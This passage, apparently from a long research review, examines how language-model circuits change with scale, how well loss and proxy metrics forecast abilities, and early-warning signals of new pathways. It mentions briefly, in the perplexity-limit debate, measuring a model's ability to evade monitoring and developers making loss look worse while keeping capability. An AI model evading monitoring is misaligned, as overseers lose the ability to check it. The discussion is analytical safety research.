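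The table does not rule out a mechanism for Write and Read in the smallest model. That model still answered 34 per cent of test questions correctly and extracted 54 per cent of the relevant facts, so something inside it performs these steps at least some of the time. Its features for these steps were spread over ten layers, so removing only ten features may miss most of the mechanism. The method also holds attention patterns fixed and traces only MLP layers, so it could miss a route that depends on changes in attention.

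The results for larger models strengthen this doubt. The gap for Manage nearly disappears at 14 billion parameters, although Mao and colleagues found the same two-stage organisation there. For Write at 8 billion, removing 100 features instead of ten increased the gap from 0.224 to 0.358. The gap therefore depends on how concentrated a circuit is as well as on whether it exists. Mao and colleagues report this wider test for the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, where it would matter most.

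The order also depends on the form of the answer. In a second memory system, A-MEM, the Write step produces keywords and tags instead of free sentences, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had a sizeable gap for it. Manage requires a choice among only four words. Routing and content may therefore differ partly because one has constrained output and the other open-ended output, so Mao and colleagues claim the order only for the first system, mem0.

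In models with at least 4 billion parameters, Write and Read share a cluster of features in the last layers. Mao and colleagues argue that the model also uses this cluster to base ordinary answers on information in a prompt, and that memory prompts "recruit" it instead of creating a new one. If so, the larger models gained a general mechanism that happens to serve memory. Mao and colleagues did not test Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version, so the cluster could first appear anywhere between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

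### Does factual recall move to the first layer?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports what would be the most dramatic change. In Qwen2.5 models, the attention heads that matter most for recalling facts appear to move from layer 4 at 0.5 billion parameters to layer 0, the first layer, at 1.5 and 7 billion. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition. The main evidence comes from switching off attention in layer 0 while the models completed sentences such as "The capital of France is":

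| Model | Most important head | Loss of accuracy without layer 0 attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Layer 4 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Layer 0 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Layer 0 | 93% |

Venkatesh's published account is inconsistent on two points. In one passage, Venkatesh reports that breaking recall in the smallest model required removing eight heads, but the results table and another passage list only one. If one is correct, removing a single head breaks recall in all three models, and only the location of that head changes. Venkatesh also describes the last column of the table above both as the effect of removing all heads in layer 0 and as that of removing a single shared head.

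A "single head" is also a larger unit in the Qwen2.5 models than in Pythia, because several query heads in Qwen2.5 share one set of keys and values, while each head in Pythia has its own. Removing one shared set disables six query heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is half the heads in the layer, and seven in each of the other two models. This makes Qwen2.5's circuits look more concentrated than Pythia's even if they are not.

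More seriously, the result may have little to do with facts. Every later layer builds on the output of layer 0, so damage there could disrupt almost anything. Venkatesh's own results support this. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same head in layer 0 has the largest effect on both factual recall and the recipient task. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top heads for the two tasks share one set of keys and values. Recalling facts and tracking the names in a sentence probably don't depend on the same specialised circuit, but a component that prepares the input for all later layers would affect both.

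Venkatesh removed heads from other layers as a control, and this caused no such damage. That shows that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that it recalls facts. A better control would measure how much the layer 0 ablation harms the prediction of ordinary text. Patching could then test whether layer 0 carries the fact itself. If it does, copying the layer's output from a prompt about Japan into one about France should change "Paris" to "Tokyo", even when the word "France" remains available elsewhere. Another reason for caution is that Choe and colleagues found that the apparent importance of attention for a Qwen model's recall depended on the type of intervention.

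The general importance of layer 0 may change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but three models with one training run each cannot show whether the change is abrupt. Venkatesh's title refers to a separate claim, that attention design matters more than size. Venkatesh bases this claim on a comparison of Qwen2.5 with Pythia, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data and methods.

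### Added, strengthened or moved

The four kinds of change defined for the repeated-sequence circuit separate these cases better than the word "emergence":

| Task and sizes | Most likely change | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme in Gemma 3, 12 to 27 billion | Addition: the line break joins the last word as a source | How sudden the change is, and whether size caused it |
| "An" in Qwen3, 1.7 to 4 billion | Possibly addition | Whether the smaller models have features that the transcoders missed |
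| "An" in Qwen3, 4 to 14 billion | Strengthening: planning features become active more reliably | Whether every step is the same at each size |
| Write and Read in Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion | Addition, or concentration of a mechanism that was already there | What the smallest model uses instead |
| Facts in Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Reported as relocation | Whether layer 0 has anything specific to do with facts |

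None of these studies shows a larger model using a different algorithm in place of the smaller model's. The closest case is the rhyme, where the old route stays available but has less influence in late layers. A new route is also not necessarily more general. Li and Webb's large transformer solved a pattern task without the abstract code that the small one had learned.

The cases also differ in how closely performance tracks the internal mechanism. Models choose between "a" and "an" more accurately as their planning features become more active. With couplets, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models can both rhyme, and only an intervention reveals that they do it differently.

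### Do the sizes share a training recipe?

A comparison within one family is cleaner than one between developers, but models in a family can still differ in more than size. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists several differences:

| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Longest input in tokens | Accepts images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 32,000 | No |
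| 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 128,000 | Yes |
| 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 128,000 | Yes |
| 27 billion | 14 trillion | About 520 | 128,000 | Yes |

Between 1 and 12 billion parameters, training data also grows sixfold, so either the data or the model size could explain the rising probe signal. The comparison between the two largest models, which matters most for the new route, is better controlled. They share the same general design and image encoder. The larger one has 2.25 times as many parameters but was trained on only 17 per cent more tokens, so its training compute is about 2.6 times as large. The extra parameters are therefore the most obvious candidate for the cause of the new route.

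All four models were also trained by distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's next-token probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on the earlier family, describes the same method for that family's smaller models. Distillation might help explain why researchers have found the line-break route in Gemma but not in Qwen3 or Llama, though nobody has tested this. It cannot by itself explain the difference between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, since Google trained both this way.

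Chance is harder to exclude. Google released one pretrained model of each size, and the instruction-tuned versions come from the same pretraining runs, so they are not separate evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that small transformers of the same size could learn different rules depending on their seed. In another run, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 might likewise have formed the line-break route that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 formed in its only released run. Testing this would require training both sizes several times on the same data and repeating Ma and Rui's patching test on every run.

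## Can small models forecast the abilities of larger ones?

Before developers pay for a large training run, they want to know how well the model will perform. They can forecast its test score without knowing how it will produce its answers. For example, they could have predicted that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would rhyme well without knowing that it would use the line break. Such forecasts work best when small models can already do part of the task. When every small model scores at chance, forecasters have much less evidence, and one method for that case has succeeded only up to about four times the compute.

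### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps:

1. Train small models, fit a scaling law to their pretraining loss, and extrapolate to the loss that a larger model should reach with the planned compute.
2. Plot the test scores of existing models against their loss, fit a curve, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

Any error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted score. If a score rises by 10 points each time the loss falls by 0.1, a loss forecast that is off by 0.05 makes the score forecast off by 5 points.

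Poor tuning is one source of error in the loss forecast. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 training configurations per size to get an accurate scaling law, and they found that good configurations were rarer among small models. Only 7.9 per cent of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations at each size therefore has about a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73 per cent chance with the large one. The small models will tend to look worse than they should, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

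Good tuning does not make distant extrapolation safe. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to different samples of runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because their estimates of the irreducible loss (the loss of an ideal predictor) varied widely. Two invented laws illustrate the problem, with x as the size of a model relative to the smallest one:

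| Relative size x | 1.80 + 1.20x^−0.30 | 2.00 + 1.00x^−0.396 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 2.06 |

Ordinary noise would make it impossible to choose between these laws using only the models in the first three rows. But for a model a hundred times larger than the largest of those, the laws' predictions differ by 0.11.

The assumptions behind an extrapolation can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared putting a transformer's normalisation layers before each component with putting them after. Putting them before worked better at every size they explored. When they extrapolated with a separate irreducible loss for each design, they predicted that putting the layers after would eventually work better, but when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, they predicted that it never would. They recommend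 comparing designs at sizes close to those tested and not relying on extrapolation alone.

### When the same loss means the same ability

Predicting scores from loss assumes that models with equal loss perform equally well. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that this holds across model sizes, architectures and training settings as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Lourie's team confirmed this for its own two designs on several easy tests, where accuracy plotted against loss followed the same curve for both.

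Even if models with equal loss have equal ability, the curve relating loss to ability can be hard to extrapolate. An earlier study led by Lourie, also from 2025, found that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, scores stay flat and then rise, get worse with scale, or fall and then recover. If no existing model has reached a loss of 2.0, a forecaster may know that any two models that reach it will get the same score, but not know what that score will be.

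Loss predicts ability much less well when the training data changes. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by loss on general web text and by accuracy on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models also differed in what their developers did after pretraining, so data is not the only possible reason for the weak correlation.

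Data also accounts for much of the recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han compared the models by test scores because loss on a fixed text is not a fair measure when models are trained on different data. A forecast based on last year's data may therefore fail because developers have since improved the data, which is what they work on most.

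Loss also depends on how confident a model is, while accuracy depends only on which answer it prefers. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.80. Its average loss is 0.50. A second model gets 85 per cent right but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Each mistake then adds so much loss that its average is 0.70, higher than the first model's even though it is more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the general point that a more confident model has better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

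### The wrong options in a multiple-choice test

Multiple-choice tests add a further difficulty, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They followed the calculation that turns a model's output into a score:

1. The model gives the right answer a certain log-probability, which scale predicts well.
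2. Researchers convert this into a probability.
3. They divide it by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. The model earns a point if the right option has the largest share.

Each stage weakens the relationship with scale. The third weakens it especially, because it brings in the probabilities of specific wrong options. Pretraining loss provides little information about these, since it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

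Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.06, perhaps because it has learned that both are plausible answers. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model picks the wrong option. Averaging over many questions hides individual reversals, but the average score still depends on how the probabilities of wrong options change with scale, so a forecaster has to predict those too. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that scaling laws for them might be possible.

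### Finding a signal below the threshold

A fitted curve is of little use for forecasting if every available model scores at chance, because many curves fit those scores equally well and each can start to rise at a different model size.

For tasks with freely written answers, one remedy is to measure very small success rates. PassUntil, a method that Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Predicting emergent abilities with infinite resolution evaluation* (2024), has a model keep generating answers until one passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts on average. Repeated sampling can distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in ten thousand, although both would usually score zero on a small test. Researchers can then extrapolate these rates to larger models. The method needs an automatic way to check answers,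 and it helps little with four-option tests, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took a different approach. Finetuning means training a finished model further, here on examples of the task in question. They found that finetuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. In other words, weaker models could do the task after finetuning. The more examples they used, the further the threshold moved, so they could measure it at several points within reach and extrapolate to the point that was not:

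1. They took checkpoints of a small model that did no better than chance from an ordinary prompt.
2. They finetuned each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, n.
3. They fitted the scores with a line that is flat down to a threshold loss T and then rises: score = b + s × max(T − L, 0). Here L is the pretraining loss, b is the score before the rise, and s is the slope.
4. They let the threshold depend on the number of examples, T(n) = k(log n)^α + c, and fitted all the constants together. They call this formula an emergence law.
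5. They set n to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. T(n) is then the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to improve.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, by fitting the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and checking the result against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Using checkpoints from one run in place of models of many sizes is usually risky, but it has some support here because models of all three sizes scored about the same at the same loss, both before and after finetuning.

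With all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. Snell and colleagues then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast:

| Test | What it covers | Compute between the forecast and the first model past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
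| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A fourfold increase in compute only doubles the parameters and the training data. Forecasts from weaker checkpoints missed by more than 0.1, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though an earlier one had succeeded. Snell and colleagues compare their results with OpenAI's forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold range of compute and concerned abilities that smaller models already had.

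The test was also easier than a real forecast in one respect. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which they knew that larger OpenLLaMA models would beat chance. They therefore could not measure how often the method predicts a threshold for an ability that never emerges.

They also forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be before its results improved markedly on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions solved 0.04 per cent of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter version 0.16 per cent. The emergence law put the threshold at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model, which corresponds on the LLaMA 2 scaling law to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can yet check this forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. A tolerance of 0.1 in loss would be generous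 for large models, since at this scale it covers a two- to threefold difference in parameters.

Snell and colleagues do not know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up an internal change that more pretraining would also have produced, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. They also warn that the law may not hold for models with a different architecture or models trained by distillation, as Gemma 3 was.

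### Reading along with an expert

Patel and colleagues look for early signs of ability without finetuning. They run a model on a worked solution by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger AI model, and record the model's predictions for each token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the next step when given the previous ones. They calculate ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses. Each can be averaged in eight ways, for instance with more weight on rare tokens, which gives 80 "proxy metrics".

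One experiment used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as much training. Across ten tests, the average error was 2.4 percentage points for a curve fitted using a proxy metric, 5.9 for one using loss and 5.5 for one using compute. On MMLU, the errors were 0.1, 3.6 and 5.8 points, respectively.

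The proxy's advantage was uneven. It gave the best forecast on five of the ten tests, but on OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. Each test had only one final score to predict, so some of the very small errors are probably luck. The experiment also followed a single model through training, so it does not show that the same curves would predict a larger model's scores.

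Patel and colleagues did compare sizes in another experiment, with the less demanding goal of finding which of 25 text collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. The best proxy metric, applied to models with 4 million parameters, ranked more than 85 per cent of pairs of collections correctly. Comparing small models by their test scores needed about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. Very small models can therefore help developers choose between options, even where they cannot predict the final score. No single metric was best for every purpose, so developers also have to choose a suitable one from the 80.

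### Forecasts from other developers' models

Forecasters who do not train their own models can use published results. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from training compute and prompt length, without using loss. They fitted their formula to versions of two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested it on five other models. Most errors were near or below 5 points, but the formula underestimated a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model by 26 points on common-sense reasoning. For the three test models trained with more compute than any in the fit, up to roughly 13 times as much, the largest error was about 10 points.

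Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what developers can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute, once they have also done the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one. From thousands of models, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent exceed at each level of compute. They modelled this boundary as an S-shaped curve:

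q(z) = y₀ + H/(1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, H is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of pretraining, the boundary is 83 per cent on an instruction-following test and 54 per cent on hard mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, with periods running up to March 2025. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. That margin is wide, because it allows the share above the boundary to be anything from zero to 4 per cent, double the intended share. The error averaged 2.2 points over all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a constant boundary that ignored compute. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding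 the old boundary at the same compute.

They also checked the curve only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether a known relationship lasts as methods change, but not whether it extends to larger models. The drift in mathematics suggests that better training methods can make a forecast out of date even without more compute.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

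Much of that improvement now comes after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt problems and reward it for good results, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Researchers measure pretraining loss before this stage, so reinforcement learning cannot change it.

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of ability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a forecast based on loss alone would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

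How far raw pretrained models fall below the boundary depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that these models were already close to it on a test of professional knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Loss should therefore be a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons.

Evidence on how the gains from reinforcement learning grow over time is less direct. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. These rates are per year, not per unit of compute, so they cannot replace a scaling law. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says the two developments only roughly coincide.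 Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the whole cause.

Patel and colleagues tested this more directly, on a small scale, by following a version of OLMo-3-7B through the training that came after pretraining. Proxy metrics from early checkpoints predicted the values of the same metrics at nearly twice the compute, with an average error of 3.8 per cent of the range they covered. The metrics also tracked accuracy at those checkpoints, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The test covered only one model and a twofold extrapolation, but it suggests that this stage of training can follow a regular curve.

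### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, the question of what loss can forecast became part of a debate about safety. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an article by OpenAI's chief scientist that includes the company's own figures, proposes that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which Pachocki suggests limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

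The proposal relies on Pachocki's expectation that major new capabilities will appear at a log-perplexity (the same quantity as the loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's scale.

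The window is narrow by the standards of current forecasts. Snell and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true threshold, five times the width of the window. The two losses come from different texts and models, so the comparison is rough.

Models may also pass through the window quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the window would take nearly 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is.

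Developers would also have to agree on how to measure the loss. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but two models with equal loss can still have different abilities because they were trained on different data.

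Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技 summarises them:

- Loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. A limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
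- Developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- A limit on pretraining alone would encourage more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that people did not intend.

The second drawback also matters for forecasting, because the relationship between loss and ability was observed in models whose developers were trying to lower the loss. If some developers had a reason to keep the loss high, forecasters could no longer use past data to infer a model's ability from its loss.

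As 凤凰网科技 reports, Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would capture what reinforcement learning adds. Developers can estimate a model's loss before training it, but they can test its finished abilities only once the model exists.

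## Can a change of pathway be seen before it happens?

Forecasting a new pathway, unlike forecasting a test score, requires evidence about a model's internal pathways, and the value of that evidence depends on when it becomes available. Suppose a new circuit takes control of the output at step 10,000. A measurement that indicates that date at step 8,000 predicts the change. One that changes only at step 10,000 detects it, and one that requires checkpoints from the entire run can only help explain it afterwards. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have gathered nearly all evidence for early-warning signals in hindsight, by studying a finished mechanism, deriving a quantity to track, and then calculating it for earlier checkpoints.

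### Splitting up a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes under a smooth loss curve without deciding in advance which skills to look for. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss both by example and by the direction in which the network's parameters move:

1. At regular intervals, find the direction in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, and add it to a list.
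2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction. This is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction multiplied by the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives a separate loss curve for every example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

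One test of POLCA used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position in the answer, but not by whether they needed a carry. In the best group from ordinary loss, 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group from POLCA. POLCA produces a set of groups for every direction, which gives it more chances to reach a high percentage, but a group from one of its two main directions also reached 90 per cent. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

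There is less evidence that these changes were abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups in the addition task had an average date after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. Learning therefore continued without being visible in the overall loss, but these dates don't show how sudden it was.

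POLCA can explain changes only after training ends, because it discards directions along which the loss has not fallen by then. The directions it identifies are in parameter space, so researchers would still have to work out which attention heads or MLP layers they affect.

### Stages in the loss landscape

The local learning coefficient measures how freely a network's parameters can change without increasing the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor,

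V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the coefficient. With one weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Mathematicians call a landscape with many such harmless changes degenerate, and a lower λ means more degeneracy and, roughly, a simpler model. For a real network, researchers estimate λ by letting the parameters wander randomly near their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

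Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ was flat, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which tokens usually follow the current one |
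| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and the model gained more from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The second stage may provide an early warning. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. However, Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit. A forecaster would have to pick out those heads from all the others before the circuit formed.

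Training runs with other seeds had similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues did not show that changes in the coefficient λ cause changes in the circuits. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition. They also describe later work in which researchers calculated it for single attention heads. The curves separated heads by function and led the researchers to a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Calculating the coefficient for single heads takes a lot of computation, however, and researchers have so far done it only on toy models.

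### Comparing a model's text before and after

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, looked for transitions without opening the model. For each point in training, they compared the text that the model generates at several checkpoints before it with the text from the same number of checkpoints after it. If P(x) and Q(x) are the average probabilities of a text x before and after, their main measure is equal to

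D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

D is 0 if the two sets of checkpoints generate every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. A peak in D marks a rapid change.

With short prompts, the change in Pythia's text peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each time, the text changed at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been, so these peaks did not mark lasting transitions. When Arnold and colleagues averaged over six checkpoints on each side, a peak near step 80,000 remained. One layer's weights also changed quickly around then, but it is unclear whether the two changes are connected.

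A peak can appear without a new mechanism. Arnold and colleagues also varied the prompt, which was just a number, and found that Pythia's output changed sharply between 2020 and 2021, probably because its tokenizer starts to split numbers into two tokens at 2021.

This method detects changes with a delay, because calculating D for a given point requires six checkpoints on each side of it. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the delay is about 6,000 steps. The method would also miss a new pathway that produces the same text as the old one.

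### Recall circuits that form before the facts

Experiments on factual recall provide a clearer sign of an approaching ability. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies, each with six facts about a person, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on new wordings, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences. The model soon learned which answers were common overall. Its loss then stayed at the lowest level possible without information about individuals, and it learned facts about each person only later.

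To find out what developed during this plateau, they trained a second model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with those from a saved checkpoint of the first. Patterns from later in the plateau made the second model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed its plateau. The first model's attention to the person's name also increased while accuracy stayed near zero, so the circuit formed before the ability appeared.

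Someone watching this circuit could still have misjudged when the model would learn the facts. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because the model at first attended to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "was born in", and neglected the name. Heads that combine the parts of a name formed within a few hundred steps, perhaps because they help predict the wording of the next sentence. Anyone who took these heads as a sign that the model was about to learn the facts would have expected it to happen far too early.

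The number of people in the training data is a simpler guide to the plateau's length. Averaged over five seeds, the length grew almost in proportion to that number, so researchers could estimate it for a larger population from a few short runs. Zucchet and colleagues did not make such a forecast.

Internal changes are harder to read in a full-size model. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi et al., 2025) examined how OLMo-7B recalls 160 facts, using 40 checkpoints from 20 to 838 billion training tokens and the final model at about 2.7 trillion. For each predicted token, the study traced the largest contributions back through the network. The number of attention heads involved rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, while the MLP layers were more stable. Accuracy reached 80 per cent after about 105 billion tokens for facts about locations, but only after about 290 billion for people's names.

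Heads that contributed only to particular facts changed the most. Their overlap between the last checkpoint and the final model was 20 per cent, although nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two. Hakimi and colleagues described these changes in detail but did not test whether any signal could predict them. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) found that in models that continued training on new facts, the share of heads that move information towards the answer rose gradually from nearly zero, then levelled off once the circuit had formed.

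### A representation that improves smoothly

Some internal structure develops regularly enough to extrapolate. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of the letters A, B and C from a random process with three hidden states. The letters give only partial information about the current state, so an ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. Because these probabilities add up to 1, they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, which is a simple case of a simplex. Earlier research had found that transformers represent this point in their activations, where a linear probe can read it.

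Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 models with different seeds for 10 million steps. The probe's error and the part of the prediction loss that an ideal predictor would avoid both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws in the number of training steps. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually began to rise. About 50 million steps into that run, Farrugia-Roberts worked out an explanation and used it to predict that the error would level off, which it then did.

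This happens because the network approaches a final representation close to the ideal one but not equal to it. In one dimension, let g be the network's remaining distance to its final representation and δ the distance between the final and ideal representations. If the network passes the ideal on its way, the squared error is (g − δ)². With δ = 0.1, the error is 0.81 when g is 1, 0.01 when g is 0.2, zero when g is 0.1, and 0.01 again when g reaches zero.

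This counts as a prediction about internal structure, but a modest one. It concerned the shape of one curve in one run, and a simple version of the model did not fit the numbers. Farrugia-Roberts varied the number of training steps and kept the number of parameters fixed. The representation became more precise, but there was no sign of a new route. The experiment also did not test whether better representations caused the better predictions.

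### Information that no component uses

A change of pathway is hard to predict mainly because a network can contain information without using it. A new pathway needs one component that writes the information and a later one that reads it, but a probe's accuracy can rise when only the first exists.

In Gemma 3, a probe finds the rhyme at the line break in both the 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, but only the larger model uses it there. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the probe found the rhyme would therefore have been right about the larger model and raised a false alarm on the smaller one. Extrapolating the probe's signal to larger models would not have helped, because the signal contains no information about when a later component will start to read the line break.

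Interventions can reveal an incomplete pathway that neither a probe nor a test score would show. For example, boosting the planning features in mid-sized Qwen3 models made "an" more likely. But interventions do not predict when the change will happen, and neither did the progress measures for grokking.

### Circuits that move during further training

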